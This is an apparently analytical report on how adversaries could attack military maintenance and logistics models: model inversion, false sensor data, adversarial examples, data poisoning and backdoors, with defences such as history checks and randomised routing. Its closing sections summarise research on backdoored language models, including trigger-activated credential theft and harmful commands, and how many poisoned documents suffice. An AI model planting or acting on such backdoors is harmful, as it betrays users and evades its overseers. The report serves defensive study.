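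Differential privacy is also unsuited to many military purposes because it hides individual records while keeping facts about the group as accurate as possible. A force's secret is often a fact about the group, such as how fast a type of engine wears out in the desert. NIST reports that several attempts to prevent property inference with differential privacy failed, and that the technique gives no guarantee against model extraction.

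### Testing military models for inversion

The most direct military work on inversion comes from a contractor, Concurrent Technologies Corporation, and the US Military Academy at West Point. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, built a tool that attacks an image classifier before its owner deploys it. The tool reconstructs images for each class the model recognises, and a second model that handles both pictures and text writes captions for them. Four percentages then measure the leakage:

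- Quality loss is how often a separate classifier, trained on other data, puts the reconstructed images in the right class.
- Feature loss is how often the captions point to the right class.
- Label loss is how often the picture-and-text model chooses the right class name for the images.
- Model stealing loss is how well a substitute classifier, after extra training on the reconstructed images, recognises the target's original training images.

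The risk score is the average of the four. A score below 55% counts as low risk, 55 to 65% as medium, and above 65% as high.

On a public set of everyday images in ten classes, the score depended heavily on the model's design. In one set of trials, VGG16 scored 69%, MobileNetV2 64% and ResNet50 56%. Reconstructing 100 images per class instead of ten made little difference.

Shumaker and colleagues then tried a public dataset of military vehicles, using five classes such as tanks and self-propelled artillery. The score was only 40.9%, and even that overstates the leakage. It includes a quality loss of 100%, but the tool keeps only images that the target model already classifies correctly, and the researchers acknowledge that this measure does not capture what the images look like. The other three measures averaged 21%, close to the 20% expected from blind guessing among five classes. They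 averaged 29% after the researchers tuned their tools on the target's own training data, which a real attacker would not have.

The attack recovered very little, perhaps because the target was a weak model that classified only about 70% of new images correctly. The experiment is not evidence about maintenance models, which mostly take numbers rather than images as input. Their owners could still copy the practice of attacking a model before release, replacing the captions with something like the error rate that Gorgé and colleagues used.

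### Limiting queries and adding noise

Owners can make both attacks harder by limiting each user's queries or making the answers less precise. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) identifies a trade-off between a model's usefulness and its security.

A query limit slows an adversary who is copying a model from its outputs. If a copy takes 10,000 queries and each account may submit 200 a day (both numbers are invented), one account needs 50 days and five accounts need ten. NIST cautions that well-resourced attackers can get around such limits. The limits probably work better on a military network, where extra accounts are hard to get. They do not prevent theft of the model file or attacks that bypass the query interface. *TrEEStealer* (2026) describes a growing body of research on side channels, the clues that a running system gives off. For example, researchers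 have reconstructed simple neural networks from electromagnetic signals.

Noise has a different weakness, which is that an attacker can average it away. If a system adds fresh random noise with a standard deviation of ten hours to an estimate of remaining useful life, an attacker who asks 100 times and averages the answers will be off by about one hour. The system can prevent this by repeating the same noisy answer, but honest users then have to act on that answer too. Noise with a standard deviation of five percentage points would push a true forecast of 92% below the Marine aviation chief's 90% threshold about a third of the time, and in those cases the crew would leave a failing part in place.

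### Watching the effects

Neither measure hides the aircraft and trucks that move because of a forecast. The Russian state news agency Sputnik's report *飞行数据：美空军5架加油机和1架预警机出现在波斯湾附近* (2026) used flight-tracking data to place five American tankers and an early-warning aircraft around the Persian Gulf on 24 July. Earlier that month, Al Jazeera's open-source unit had tracked seven KC-135 tankers over Europe and the Mediterranean. According to Iran Press News' *فلایت‌رادار از بازگشت هواپیماهای سوخت‌رسان آمریکا به منطقه خبر داد* (2026), the unit noted that the flights resembled ones it had recorded in February. Together, the seven tankers could carry up to about 635 tonnes of fuel.

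An observer like this cannot extract a model in the strict sense. They see the flights that result from a decision but not its inputs, and human judgement, weather and politics also shape that decision. They also cannot choose informative test cases and have to wait for whatever happens. But an enemy planning an ambush only needs to learn the habits of the people who use the model, and access controls do not stop anyone from watching a road.

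An enemy may be able to predict supply routes even without watching them. *Contested Logistics* (Smith, 2024), an article in the US Army's sustainment magazine, points out that standard algorithms find the cheapest route through a road network, and that an enemy with the same information can run them too. Smith, who teaches operations research at Army Sustainment University, argues for "irrational, non-optimal, and unpredictable actions".

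At a conference on 22 September 2026, Gen. Randall Reed, who heads US Transportation Command, similarly called supply systems built for just-in-time delivery in a trusted environment a "self-induced vulnerability", because adversaries can use AI to analyse their regular patterns (DefenseScoop, *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*, 2026). He wants to move to "sustainable, randomized push logistics", in which headquarters sends supplies forward without waiting for units to ask, and AI would help randomise the routes. He did not say that the command already routes supplies this way, and he conceded that scarce data, flawed synthetic data and a shortage of computing power are obstacles to the plan. Reed also warned that enemies could manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into catastrophic decisions.

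### How to randomise a route

Analysts can use contested logistics games to work out how to randomise well. In these zero-sum games, one player moves supplies across a map while the other attacks a limited number of links, and each chooses without seeing the other's choice.

In an invented example, one convoy a day takes one of two roads. It can deliver 100 tonnes by route A or 60 by route B. The enemy can ambush one route a day, and an ambushed convoy delivers nothing.

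| | Enemy ambushes A | Enemy ambushes B |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy takes A | 0 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Convoy takes B | 60 tonnes | 0 tonnes |

Suppose a convoy can deliver 100 tonnes by road A or 60 tonnes by road B, but nothing if it is ambushed. A planner who always takes A delivers nothing once the enemy notices. If the planner takes A with probability p, the expected delivery is 60(1 − p) tonnes when the enemy ambushes A and 100p tonnes when the enemy ambushes B. The planner does best against a well-informed enemy by making these equal, which gives p = 0.375 and an expected delivery of 37.5 tonnes wherever the enemy waits. The planner takes A less often than B because an ambush on A loses more cargo. If the planner used each road half the time, the enemy would always ambush A and cut the expected delivery to 30 tonnes.

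The enemy gains nothing from knowing this method. Anyone who watched the road for 100 days could estimate the 37.5% to within about five percentage points, and the planner could publish it without reducing deliveries. But the planner must keep the result of each day's draw secret. An enemy who learns it every morning ambushes the right road every time, and deliveries fall to zero. If the draw leaks on one day in ten, the average falls to 33.75 tonnes. Loading orders, fuel bookings and manifests can all reveal the draw, and the GRU was looking for manifests.

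Smith suggests a similar mix over three routes (50%, 25% and 25%) but objects that game theory depends on rational opponents. That objection is weaker here because the 37.5 tonnes are guaranteed against any enemy who doesn't know the draw, including one who chooses at random or on a hunch. A bigger danger is that a planner will misjudge what each road can carry and compute the wrong mix.

Even a partial leak can help an adversary. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which two guards protect four targets, and the defender breaks even on average if nothing leaks. Suppose the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard. If the guards always cover the same pairs of targets, the attacker can work out where both guards are, and the defender loses 1.33 points on average. Mixing the pairs while guarding each target just as often cuts the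 loss to 0.89. The best plan always guards target 1 and moves the other guard at random among the remaining targets. This cuts the loss to 0.33 because the attacker learns nothing from watching target 1. A logistics planner could likewise keep the most visible movements constant and randomise the ones that are harder to see.

### What randomising costs

In the two-road example, a planner who randomises on a day with no enemy delivers 75 tonnes on average instead of 100. Larger simulations show reductions of a similar size. *Contested Logistics* (Černý, Ling and colleagues, 2024) models two trains and two trucks carrying soldiers' equipment across southern England, using a map from a Second World War video game. The table gives the value of the deliveries for plans designed to withstand different numbers of attacked links.

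| Attacks the plan allows for | No attacks | One attack | Two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 8.3 | 0 |
| One | 25.8 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| Two | 23.3 | 15.9 | 9.3 |

A planner who prepares for two attacks loses about a quarter of the value if neither comes, but a planner who ignores two attacks that do come loses all of it. In a second scenario, based on Russian supply lines around Mariupol, the same precaution reduced the value by only 10%. A simpler method, also tested in the study, picks several good plans that overlap as little as possible and chooses among them at random. In the English scenario, this method never reached half the value of the calculated mix, so planners who vary their routes by instinct may be much less safe than they think.

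*Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025), a later study with the US Office of Naval Research, modelled single vehicles on real road maps and assumed that an attack at a bridge or similar structure stops a vehicle half the time. On the fastest route between two sites in Southern California, the enemy's best plan was five such attacks, which left the vehicle a 3% chance of getting through (0.5^5). Choosing at random from a calculated mix of routes raised that chance to about 70%. On a longer trip with more bottlenecks, the chance rose from under 2% to only 29%, because randomising helps less where there are few roads to choose from. The software found most of these mixes within about a minute.

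All these figures come from simulations with assumed odds, and they leave out some drawbacks. A force that uses several roads has to keep all of them passable, and push logistics sends some supplies to units that don't need them. The simulations also assume that the planner knows roughly how many attacks the enemy can make. In the shorter Californian case, a plan designed for the weakest enemy got only 38% of vehicles past the strongest one, about half as many as the right plan did.

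## What can an adversary gain by falsifying the data a working model reads?

An adversary who alters a readiness model's input readings can make crews pull healthy engines or keep flying worn ones, without tampering with the model itself. This attack, called false data injection, can be crude. If someone adds 20 degrees to every temperature reading from an engine, a model that works correctly will still indicate that the engine is hotter than it is.

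An adversarial example is subtler. The attacker computes a small change, usually spread over many readings, that makes the model err on data an engineer would still interpret correctly. The attacker must then get that change into the data stream, so most adversarial examples against a maintenance model would arrive by false data injection. The difference matters mainly for defence. Owners can train a model to resist adversarial examples, but a better model doesn't help against the extra 20 degrees, because it will only assess more accurately the engine that the false readings describe.

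### Where false data can enter

Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019), in *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning*, write that an attacker can falsify data at the sensor, on the link that carries its readings or in the program that processes them. In the engine-monitoring system they describe, sensors send readings to storage on the aircraft, the aircraft sends them to a ground station in batches, and the station feeds them to the model. They expect attackers to prefer the links and programs, since tampering with a sensor requires physical access.

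Some attackers may have that access. *RobustPdM* (Kundu, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) cites a US government alert warning that someone with physical access to an aircraft could attach a device to its internal data network and inject false engine, altitude and airspeed readings. Such an attacker could target the flight systems instead, but Mode and colleagues argue that existing defences would catch that sooner. Their argument is more convincing for an attacker who has reached only the ground station, where there are no flight systems to attack.

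Logistics models also take in stock reports and vehicle positions. In a hypothetical case, a depot reports 400 oil filters when it has 40, so the model sends none. The false entry misleads the model just as a hacked sensor could. Vehicle positions come mostly from satellite navigation, whose receivers calculate their location from weak radio signals. Mode and colleagues cite an experiment in which a forged signal changed the location that GPS devices reported.

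### Forty engines

Suppose a fleet has forty engines with true remaining lives of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 200 cycles. Crews remove any engine with a predicted life of 20 cycles or less. The model's predictions are perfect until someone biases its data.

| Bias in the forecast | Engines removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Engines with 5 to 20 cycles left come off |
| −15 cycles | 7 | Three engines with 25, 30 and 35 cycles left come off early |
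| +15 cycles | 1 | Three engines with 10, 15 and 20 cycles left keep flying past the limit |

The downward bias does most of its harm at the start. A base with five spare engines can cover four removals at the same time but not seven. The long-run harm is smaller. If a new engine lasts 200 cycles, crews remove it after 165 instead of 180, so the fleet needs about 9% more engines, which is expensive but bearable. An adversary would gain the most from false alarms by saving them for a week when the aircraft have to fly.

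The upward bias has no visible effect at first. The three engines still come off before they fail, because a bias of 15 uses up only part of the 20-cycle margin. But that margin exists to absorb the model's own errors. Suppose those errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 5.8 cycles, and that each engine's error stays constant. Without the attack, an engine fails in service only if the model overestimates its life by more than 20 cycles, which happens to about one engine in 3,500. With the attack, an overestimate of 5 cycles is enough, and about one engine in five fails. (Real models tend to get more accurate as failure approaches, so this is on the high side.)

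Whether an adversary does more harm by hiding a failure or by causing a needless repair depends on how much each costs. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026), a proposed safeguard for automated maintenance, assumes that a missed failure costs $50,000 and a needless repair $200, so one missed failure costs as much as 250 needless repairs. Those figures are guesses for industrial machines. A military planner cannot use a fixed ratio, because a needless repair that matters little in a quiet month may prevent a mission at another time.

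### How far experiments have moved the forecasts

All the engine experiments here use C-MAPSS, a public NASA dataset of simulated jet engines that run until they fail. Mode and colleagues falsified the readings from three of each engine's 21 sensors and kept every false reading within the limits on the manufacturer's data sheet. All three types of neural network they tested then made badly wrong estimates of remaining engine life. The convolutional network, a type popular in maintenance work, was affected most.

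Kundu and colleagues instead used computed changes, which they tested on 37 of the engines and four types of network. They let each normalised reading change by up to 0.3. Their best network had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 5.8 cycles on unaltered data. The simplest attack, which computes the change in one step, raised that to 11.2 cycles. The strongest, which takes many small steps from several random starting points, raised it to 40.6. Across the four networks, the error grew by a factor of 1.94 to 7.26, less than the factor of 11 in the paper's abstract. One network's forecast for one engine rose from 125 cycles to as many as 250, and its forecast for another fell from 132 to as few as 70.

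Kundu and colleagues call their attacks stealthy, but it is debatable whether 0.3 is a small change. It is large on their charts, which plot the readings on a scale from 0 to 0.8.

Smaller changes were enough in an experiment on motor bearings. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities* (Habibollahi Najaf Abadi, 2021) used vibration data from a two-horsepower test motor with deliberately damaged bearings. The models classified tenth-of-a-second samples as healthy or as one of three kinds of fault. The attack computed its changes on a stand-in network and applied them to seven other models. With changes of 0.05, a random forest's F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect model, fell from 1 to 0.83. The weakest model's score fell from 0.96 to 0.52. A much simpler method, which compares each sample with the most similar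 past ones, stayed at 0.99.

With changes of 0.03, the random forest labelled 498 of 658 healthy samples as faulty but only 3 of 3,693 faulty samples as healthy. Arunkumar and colleagues found a similar imbalance on the NASA engines, where computed changes could push the median forecast down by 67 cycles but up by only 8.8. False reassurance, the more dangerous aim, may not always be harder to achieve, however. Arunkumar and colleagues trained their model on lives capped at 125 cycles, so a healthy engine's forecast had little room to rise, and Kundu and colleagues doubled a forecast.

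Both older studies tried adversarial training, in which the owner adds correctly labeled attacked examples to the training data. For the bearings, altering a fifth of the training data brought the lowest score back up to 0.9. For the engines, the ordinary version of the method cut the error that the strongest attack added to the best network's forecasts from 34.5 cycles to 1.3, and made its forecasts on unaltered data only 3.5% less accurate.

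These recoveries look nearly complete because the attacks in the tests resembled the ones in training. Arunkumar and colleagues tried a related version of the defence in 2026. The retrained model gave false alarms on 3.7% of the data windows from healthy engines under one fixed attack. When the attacker recomputed the changes against the retrained model, the rate rose to 48.5%.

### Attacks on a live data stream

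More recent research has found that an attacker who acts while data are still arriving can often do less than one would expect from the older numbers. A forecasting model usually works from a sliding window of recent data, so each reading appears in many successive inputs. In the *ConfGuard* experiments, consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles.

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that earlier attacks computed changes for each window separately, and so gave the same moment several contradictory false values. An attacker can't do that to a real data stream, because each reading is already on file when later windows are processed. Su and colleagues allowed one false value per moment, at most 10% away from the true one, and attacked four modern forecasting models whose workings they knew. On data from electricity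 transformers, their best method raised the mean squared error by about 11% on average, compared with 1% to 6% for older methods under the same rule. An 11% rise is roughly 5% on the measure used for the engines. The results aren't directly comparable with the engine experiments, because the task and the size of the changes differ, but a defender should be wary of any published attack that ignores the limit of one false value per moment.

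An attacker might do more damage by choosing when to falsify the data. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) attacked forecasts of household electricity use by altering fewer than 10% of the time steps, many of them during peak demand. At those steps, the error was up to 2.42 times what an earlier, unselective attack produced. The selective attack was also harder to detect, and in one test a detector's F1 score fell from 0.369 to 0.165.

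The comparison is less reliable than it looks. *INTARG* attacks when the forecast's margin of error is unusually wide, which Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe as high confidence, although a wide margin normally means low confidence. Forecasts are probably worse at those moments anyway, and the results don't include the error for the same moments without an attack, so the false data may not account for all of the 2.42. The idea of timing an attack still fits logistics, where a demand forecast matters most when demand jumps.

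Attackers may not need access to the model. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) reports that attacks built only from data can degrade one recent type of forecaster "with relative ease".

### False reports on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

The best-known military case of false sensor inputs predates machine learning. From late 1967 the US Air Force used a system called Igloo White to find North Vietnamese supply trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*, sensors dropped along the trail sent signals to aircraft, which relayed them to a surveillance centre. Computers at the centre, in Thailand, helped analysts turn the signals into targets for air strikes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), North Vietnamese troops tried to trigger false reports by herding animals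 past the sensors and hanging urine buckets from trees.

The story is plausible but thinly supported. The magazine names no source and does not estimate how many false reports resulted. Animals could well have set off the seismic sensors, since frogs did so on their own. The buckets would have worked only on the chemical "people sniffers", and most of the roughly 20,000 sensors were seismic or acoustic. Puchalla's *Communist Defense Aerial Surveillance*, which the CIA released in 1994, describes heavy communist reliance on deception against aerial surveillance in Laos and elsewhere. This makes tricks against the sensors more likely but does not confirm any of them.

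In *The War against Trucks*, the Air Force's official history, Nalty (2005) judges that the bombing campaigns did no more than inconvenience the enemy. In the preface, he blames the jungle's concealment, North Vietnamese resilience, limited technology and poor knowledge of the trail. He does not list false sensor reports among the main causes.

Nobody could have measured the effect of deception, because the Americans did not agree on how many trucks they had hit. The Air Force claimed 20,000 destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1970–71. Senate staff noted that this was more than the US embassy believed North Vietnam had, and the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75%. A later Air Force historian found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam had imported. Without a trusted count of real trucks, analysts had no good way to tell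 how many of the convoys they had recorded did not exist.

### Checking a reading against other evidence

A second source of evidence can expose false data if the attacker does not control it. For example, a forged satellite signal could make a convoy appear 50 kilometres from its true position. A model that predicts arrivals from those positions alone would be wrong, and extra training wouldn't help, but a call from a checkpoint the convoy had just passed would reveal the error. Maintenance data allow similar checks. A worn engine generally runs hotter and burns more fuel for the same thrust, so an attacker who falsifies only the temperatures leaves them inconsistent with the fuel flow. In the experiment by Mode and colleagues, the forecasts went wrong even though 18 sensors were not falsified, so a defender should build such comparisons explicitly rather than assume that a model will detect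 the conflict by itself.

The simplest safeguard is to check that readings or forecasts fall within physical limits, but it is weak because an attacker can look the limits up. Arunkumar and colleagues built a stricter check from an engine's own history. An engine that nobody repairs cannot gain remaining life, and it should lose no more than one cycle of life per cycle flown. Their check takes the last 30 forecasts it accepted for an engine, subtracts the cycles flown since each one, and finds the median. A person reviews any new forecast that is too far from the median. In a hypothetical example, the median is 80 cycles and the permitted margin is 20. A new forecast of 45 goes to a person, although a range check would pass it because 45 cycles is an ordinary remaining life.

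The table shows how often an attacker who knows the rules could still force a harmful decision with a single false input. False-alarm percentages are shares of data windows from healthy machines, and false-reassurance percentages are shares of windows from machines close to failure.

| Data | False alarm: range check | False alarm: history check | False reassurance: range check | False reassurance: history check |
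|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA engines, one operating condition | 52.9% | 4.6% | 15.1% | 0% |
| NASA engines, six operating conditions | 22.1% | 3.8% | 80.8% | 9.9% |
| Air unit from the Porto metro | 99.8% | 10.4% | 50.0% | 18.3% |

About 3% of the engine forecasts made from unfalsified data were sent to a person, as were 7.5% of those for the metro unit. Only the metro data come from real equipment, and that test covered one unit with two failures.

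A patient attacker can get around the history check by shifting each forecast slightly, within the margin. Every false forecast that the check accepts becomes part of the history it uses next time, so the reference drifts with the attack. An idealised attacker using this method caused false alarms on 63.8% of healthy windows. The check still slowed the attack, which needed at least four steps instead of one to condemn a fully healthy engine. Updating the reference only at an inspection every 25 cycles reduced the false alarm rate to 48.0%. With inspections every 50 cycles, the rate was 65.5%, slightly worse than with no inspections, because such an old reference no longer matched the engine.

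An attacker who only wants disruption can trigger the check on purpose. In one test, this sent 96.1% of forecasts to a person, which would overwhelm a maintenance office but also reveal that something was wrong. Repairs add a problem that the simulated engines do not have. Because a repair increases an engine's remaining life, the check must use maintenance records to account for it, and a false record could make a false reading look legitimate.

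Another kind of detector looks for signs that an attacker computed the changes to the input. The one in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), a study of energy forecasting, compares several copies of the same input, each keeping one reading in four. A computed change depends on the whole sequence, so the copies tend not to match. When attackers altered 40% of the time steps, the detector missed 1.0% of attacks, but it also rejected 5.8% of unaltered inputs, although its threshold was meant to reject 1%. A detector like this would probably miss crude falsification, because adding 20 degrees to every reading changes every copy in the same way.

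Adding sensors makes falsification harder only if their readings travel by separate routes. An adversary who controls the link from the aircraft to the ground can falsify the readings of 21 sensors as easily as those of one. Igloo White partly addressed this problem. Its sensors were dropped in strings of five or six, so analysts could compare their readings and work out a convoy's speed and direction, and the crews of the relay aircraft could listen to the microphones directly. Onboard listening ended when the Air Force replaced these aircraft at the end of 1970 with a small plane that carried only a pilot, because the larger aircraft were expensive to fly and exposed a large crew to enemy fire.

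Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that only a reference the attacker cannot alter would fully stop the slow drift. For an engine, the closest thing to such a reference is an inspection by a mechanic who opens it up, and predictive maintenance saves money partly by requiring fewer of those inspections.

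## What can an adversary gain by corrupting training data or the model itself?

An adversary who corrupts a readiness model's training data can make its forecasts wrong even when every live reading is accurate, so checks on live readings don't help. An adversary can also alter the trained model directly.

### Poisoning, backdoors and tampering

Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the model itself is wrong. For example, someone could edit old repair records so that pumps that failed at 900 flight hours appear to have lasted 1,200. The next version of the model would then advise crews to leave that type of pump in place too long on every aircraft that carries it. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from an Israeli security institute, cites a 2018 medical example in which researchers misdirected models for the blood thinner warfarin by making small changes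 to patient data.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger, such as a phrase, a date or an unusual combination of readings. The model works normally the rest of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test misses the backdoor. An adversary can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data, and a dishonest developer can train one into the model directly.

Tampering with the model means replacing or editing the model file on a server, in an update or at the supplier. A digital signature reveals any change made after the supplier signed the file, but not what the supplier put in it before signing. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) acted as a dishonest publisher and trained language models that behaved normally until the system date reached a chosen year, then secretly sent out the user's credentials. Standard benchmarks did not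 distinguish these models from honestly trained ones.

### A part that seems to be going out of use

In an invented example, mechanics use 50 of a certain part every month for 36 months, and someone falsifies the records for the last three months to show 20. The table compares three simple ways to forecast the next month's demand. It also includes a case with accurate records, where a war doubles demand in the last three months.

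| Forecasting method | Last three months falsified to 20 | Demand really rises to 100 for three months |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 36 months | 47.5 | 54.2 |
| 30% weight on each new month | 30.3 | 82.9 |
| Median of 36 months | 50 | 50 |

The plain average barely changes, because only three of the 36 months are false. The second method replaces 30% of its old forecast with each new figure, so the forecast falls from 50 to 41, then 34.7, then 30.3. A unit that packs 30 parts for a 30-day deployment and uses them at the true rate runs out on day 18. The median, the middle value when the months are sorted by size, does not change unless an adversary falsifies at least 18 of the 36 months.

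The median is also slow to reflect the war. It stays at 50 until demand has been high for 18 months, while the fast method has almost caught up after three. Making a model harder to poison therefore makes it slower to respond to a real surge. More sophisticated models have the same problem, because three months of false low demand can look identical in the records to three months of real low demand.

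A planner can partly solve the problem by ordering the higher of the median and the fast forecast. The order is then 50 parts under the attack and 83 in the war. An adversary can still exploit this rule by inflating demand, but 33 unneeded parts a month usually do less harm than a shortage. A surplus of heavy or scarce parts might do more harm, since it takes up space on a ship or leaves another unit short.

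Evidence from outside the demand records helps more than a better formula. In the example, 150 parts left the shelf in three months but the records show only 60, so a physical stock count would reveal that 90 are missing.

### Retraining on field data

Each retraining on recent field data gives an adversary another chance to influence the model, and an adversary who can see the effects of one attempt can adjust the next. Retraining can also remove that influence. In the example, the fast forecast climbs back above 45 in four months once the falsification stops, so an adversary who wants a lasting effect may have to keep falsifying records.

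The model's own forecasts can distort its later training data without further action by the adversary. Suppose mechanics need more than 30 parts, but the depot sends only 30 because that was the forecast. If the depot's records count parts issued rather than parts requested, next month's record will also show 30, and the forecast will stay at 30 even though nobody is falsifying anything. Recording the requests that the depot could not fill breaks this loop, and is good practice even without an adversary.

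Outside the military, the best-known case of corrupted live learning is Microsoft's Tay chatbot, whose behaviour users rapidly changed in 2016 by talking to it. *WAPP* (2026) gives a more exact measurement for a web firewall that learns from live traffic what normal form entries look like and blocks the rest. On a username field with 990 legitimate training records, 0.2% of poisoned traffic, or about two records, noticeably degraded the firewall, and 0.5%, or about five, broke it. This kind of learner is unusually fragile because it must accept everything it classifies as normal, so a few bad examples can widen the rule. A demand forecast that averages its records would change little if five in a thousand were false, unless the false values were enormous.

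The same study tested a filter that assessed each kind of entry by signs such as how many different sources sent it and over how long a period. On a dataset in which about a tenth of the training records were poisoned, the filter raised the firewall's resilience score from 53% to 90%, compared with 62% for an older method. A logistics office could run similar checks before retraining. A fall in demand at one base, reported through one account, is more suspicious than the same fall at twelve bases. However, the experiments used controlled test applications. An enemy with access to the merged archive could also fake reports from all twelve bases.

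### Poisoning against adversarial examples

*Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021) directly compares poisoning with the adversarial examples described earlier. This Marine Corps thesis, written at the Command and Staff College with help from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, is mostly about deceiving an enemy's machines, but the comparison is as useful to a defender.

In the thesis's threat model, a defender trains a classifier on data from open sources, such as pictures of military vehicles, and uses it in the field. The attacker wants the classifier to misclassify one particular target, and can alter either the training data or the target. Strom assumed a white-box attacker, and thought this reasonable because companies publish so much about their methods.

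Strom's experiment used two clusters of randomly generated points on a plane, not vehicles. It separated them with linear discriminant analysis, a simple method that in this case draws a straight line between the clusters. An adversarial example moves the target point across the line, while the poisoning attack moves one training point far enough to shift the line past the target. Over 10,000 trials, the poisoning change averaged 164.9 times the size of the adversarial one, with a standard deviation of 29.9. The poisoned classifiers kept on average only 77.5% of their earlier accuracy.

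The gap probably arises because the method uses averages. If a cluster has 100 points, moving one by 100 units moves the cluster's average by one. If so, the ratio of 165 would depend on the size of the training set, and an attacker who could alter many records would need a smaller change to each. The result suggests that poisoning a single record is a poor way to change a single forecast. The altered record would lie so far from the others that a simple range check might catch it, and the loss of accuracy would also draw attention. But an attacker who wants to disrupt a whole fleet's forecasts might welcome that loss.

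Strom also tried a support vector machine, which sets its boundary using the training points closest to it. The poisoning worked on some targets but not others, so the comparison was inconclusive. Attackers who knew only the general pattern of the training data, not the actual points, were at a considerable disadvantage.

### How many poisoned documents does a language model need?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether the danger of poisoning depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. Researchers used to express the danger that way, which made large models look safe because few adversaries could write 0.1% of the internet. For the study, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters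 (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text, each of which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on an attack that used a fixed number of poisoned examples.

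This differs from the parts example, where the share of false months determines the result, probably because of the trigger. Clean records pull an average back towards the truth, but almost no clean document contains the trigger phrase, so the clean data does little to contradict what the model learns from the poisoned documents. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) works out part of the mathematics for a very simple network. If the poisoned share of the data falls to a sixteenth of its original value, the trigger must be four times as strong for a model that cannot learn new features, but only twice as strong for one that can.

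Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both limitations in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the initial training text of models with up to four billion parameters, gave the models a full course of clean later training, and tested whether a trigger would make them run a harmful command on a computer.

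The backdoor survived, but it took far more poisoned documents. When they made up 0.1% of the text, or roughly 500,000 documents, and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, that fell to 10.5%. With the same trigger and only 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%, in a single training run. So 250 documents is a fair estimate for a crude disruption but much too low for a dependable harmful action, at least in models of this size. The poison had no visible effect on ordinary test scores, which averaged 58.5% for the poisoned four-billion-parameter models and 58.3% for the clean one.

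An attacker must also get the documents into the training text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated planting comments on web pages and followed them through collection and filtering. Only 3.4% of pages had comments, and text extraction and quality filters removed most of those, leaving about 0.13% of all pages. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, which automated posting makes feasible.

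The two follow-up studies found different effects of model size. Hu and colleagues found that success rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, and found that later training removed more of it in larger models. That preference had no trigger, which may have made it easier to overwrite. Neither study establishes what happens in models many times larger.

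Two fine-tuning studies also differ on whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. In 161 training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues saw no backdoor take hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of clean data. The clean data did teach the model when not to misbehave. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger, which would expose the backdoor. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) planted a general liking for a person, country or religion, and found that success depended on the share. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000.

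None of these numbers applies directly to a model that reads engine temperatures or parts orders. A defender can still conclude from them that a huge archive is not a protection in itself. If a force's archive grows from one million records to ten million, the same few hundred false records may still be enough to create a backdoor, even though their effect on an average would be a tenth as large.

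### A fuel order that cuts ammunition

The most specific published scenario for a military backdoor is hypothetical. *Zero-Day Delivery* (Mohr, 2024), a law-journal article, describes attackers who poison the training data of a logistics algorithm. When the US command in Europe orders 10,000 gallons of fuel, the algorithm halves the ammunition it sends to the US command in the Indo-Pacific.

This backdoor works only if the algorithm considers European fuel orders when it decides on Pacific ammunition. Nobody could plant it in a system that forecasts each command's needs only from that command's own records. Mohr's scenario requires the kind of combined global model that American forces are only beginning to discuss. Keeping forecasts separate would be an easy defence, though it would give up whatever a combined model could learn from real links between theatres.

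The attackers also need to insert enough false examples, each pairing a 10,000-gallon order in Europe with a halved shipment in the Pacific. These records come from two commands, so the practical way to insert them is in the merged training set or through the company that builds the model. Mohr names vendors as a way in, along with the public data that developers often build on. Public data seems a poor route because it is unlikely to include real ammunition orders. An employee with access to the training set could insert the examples much more easily.

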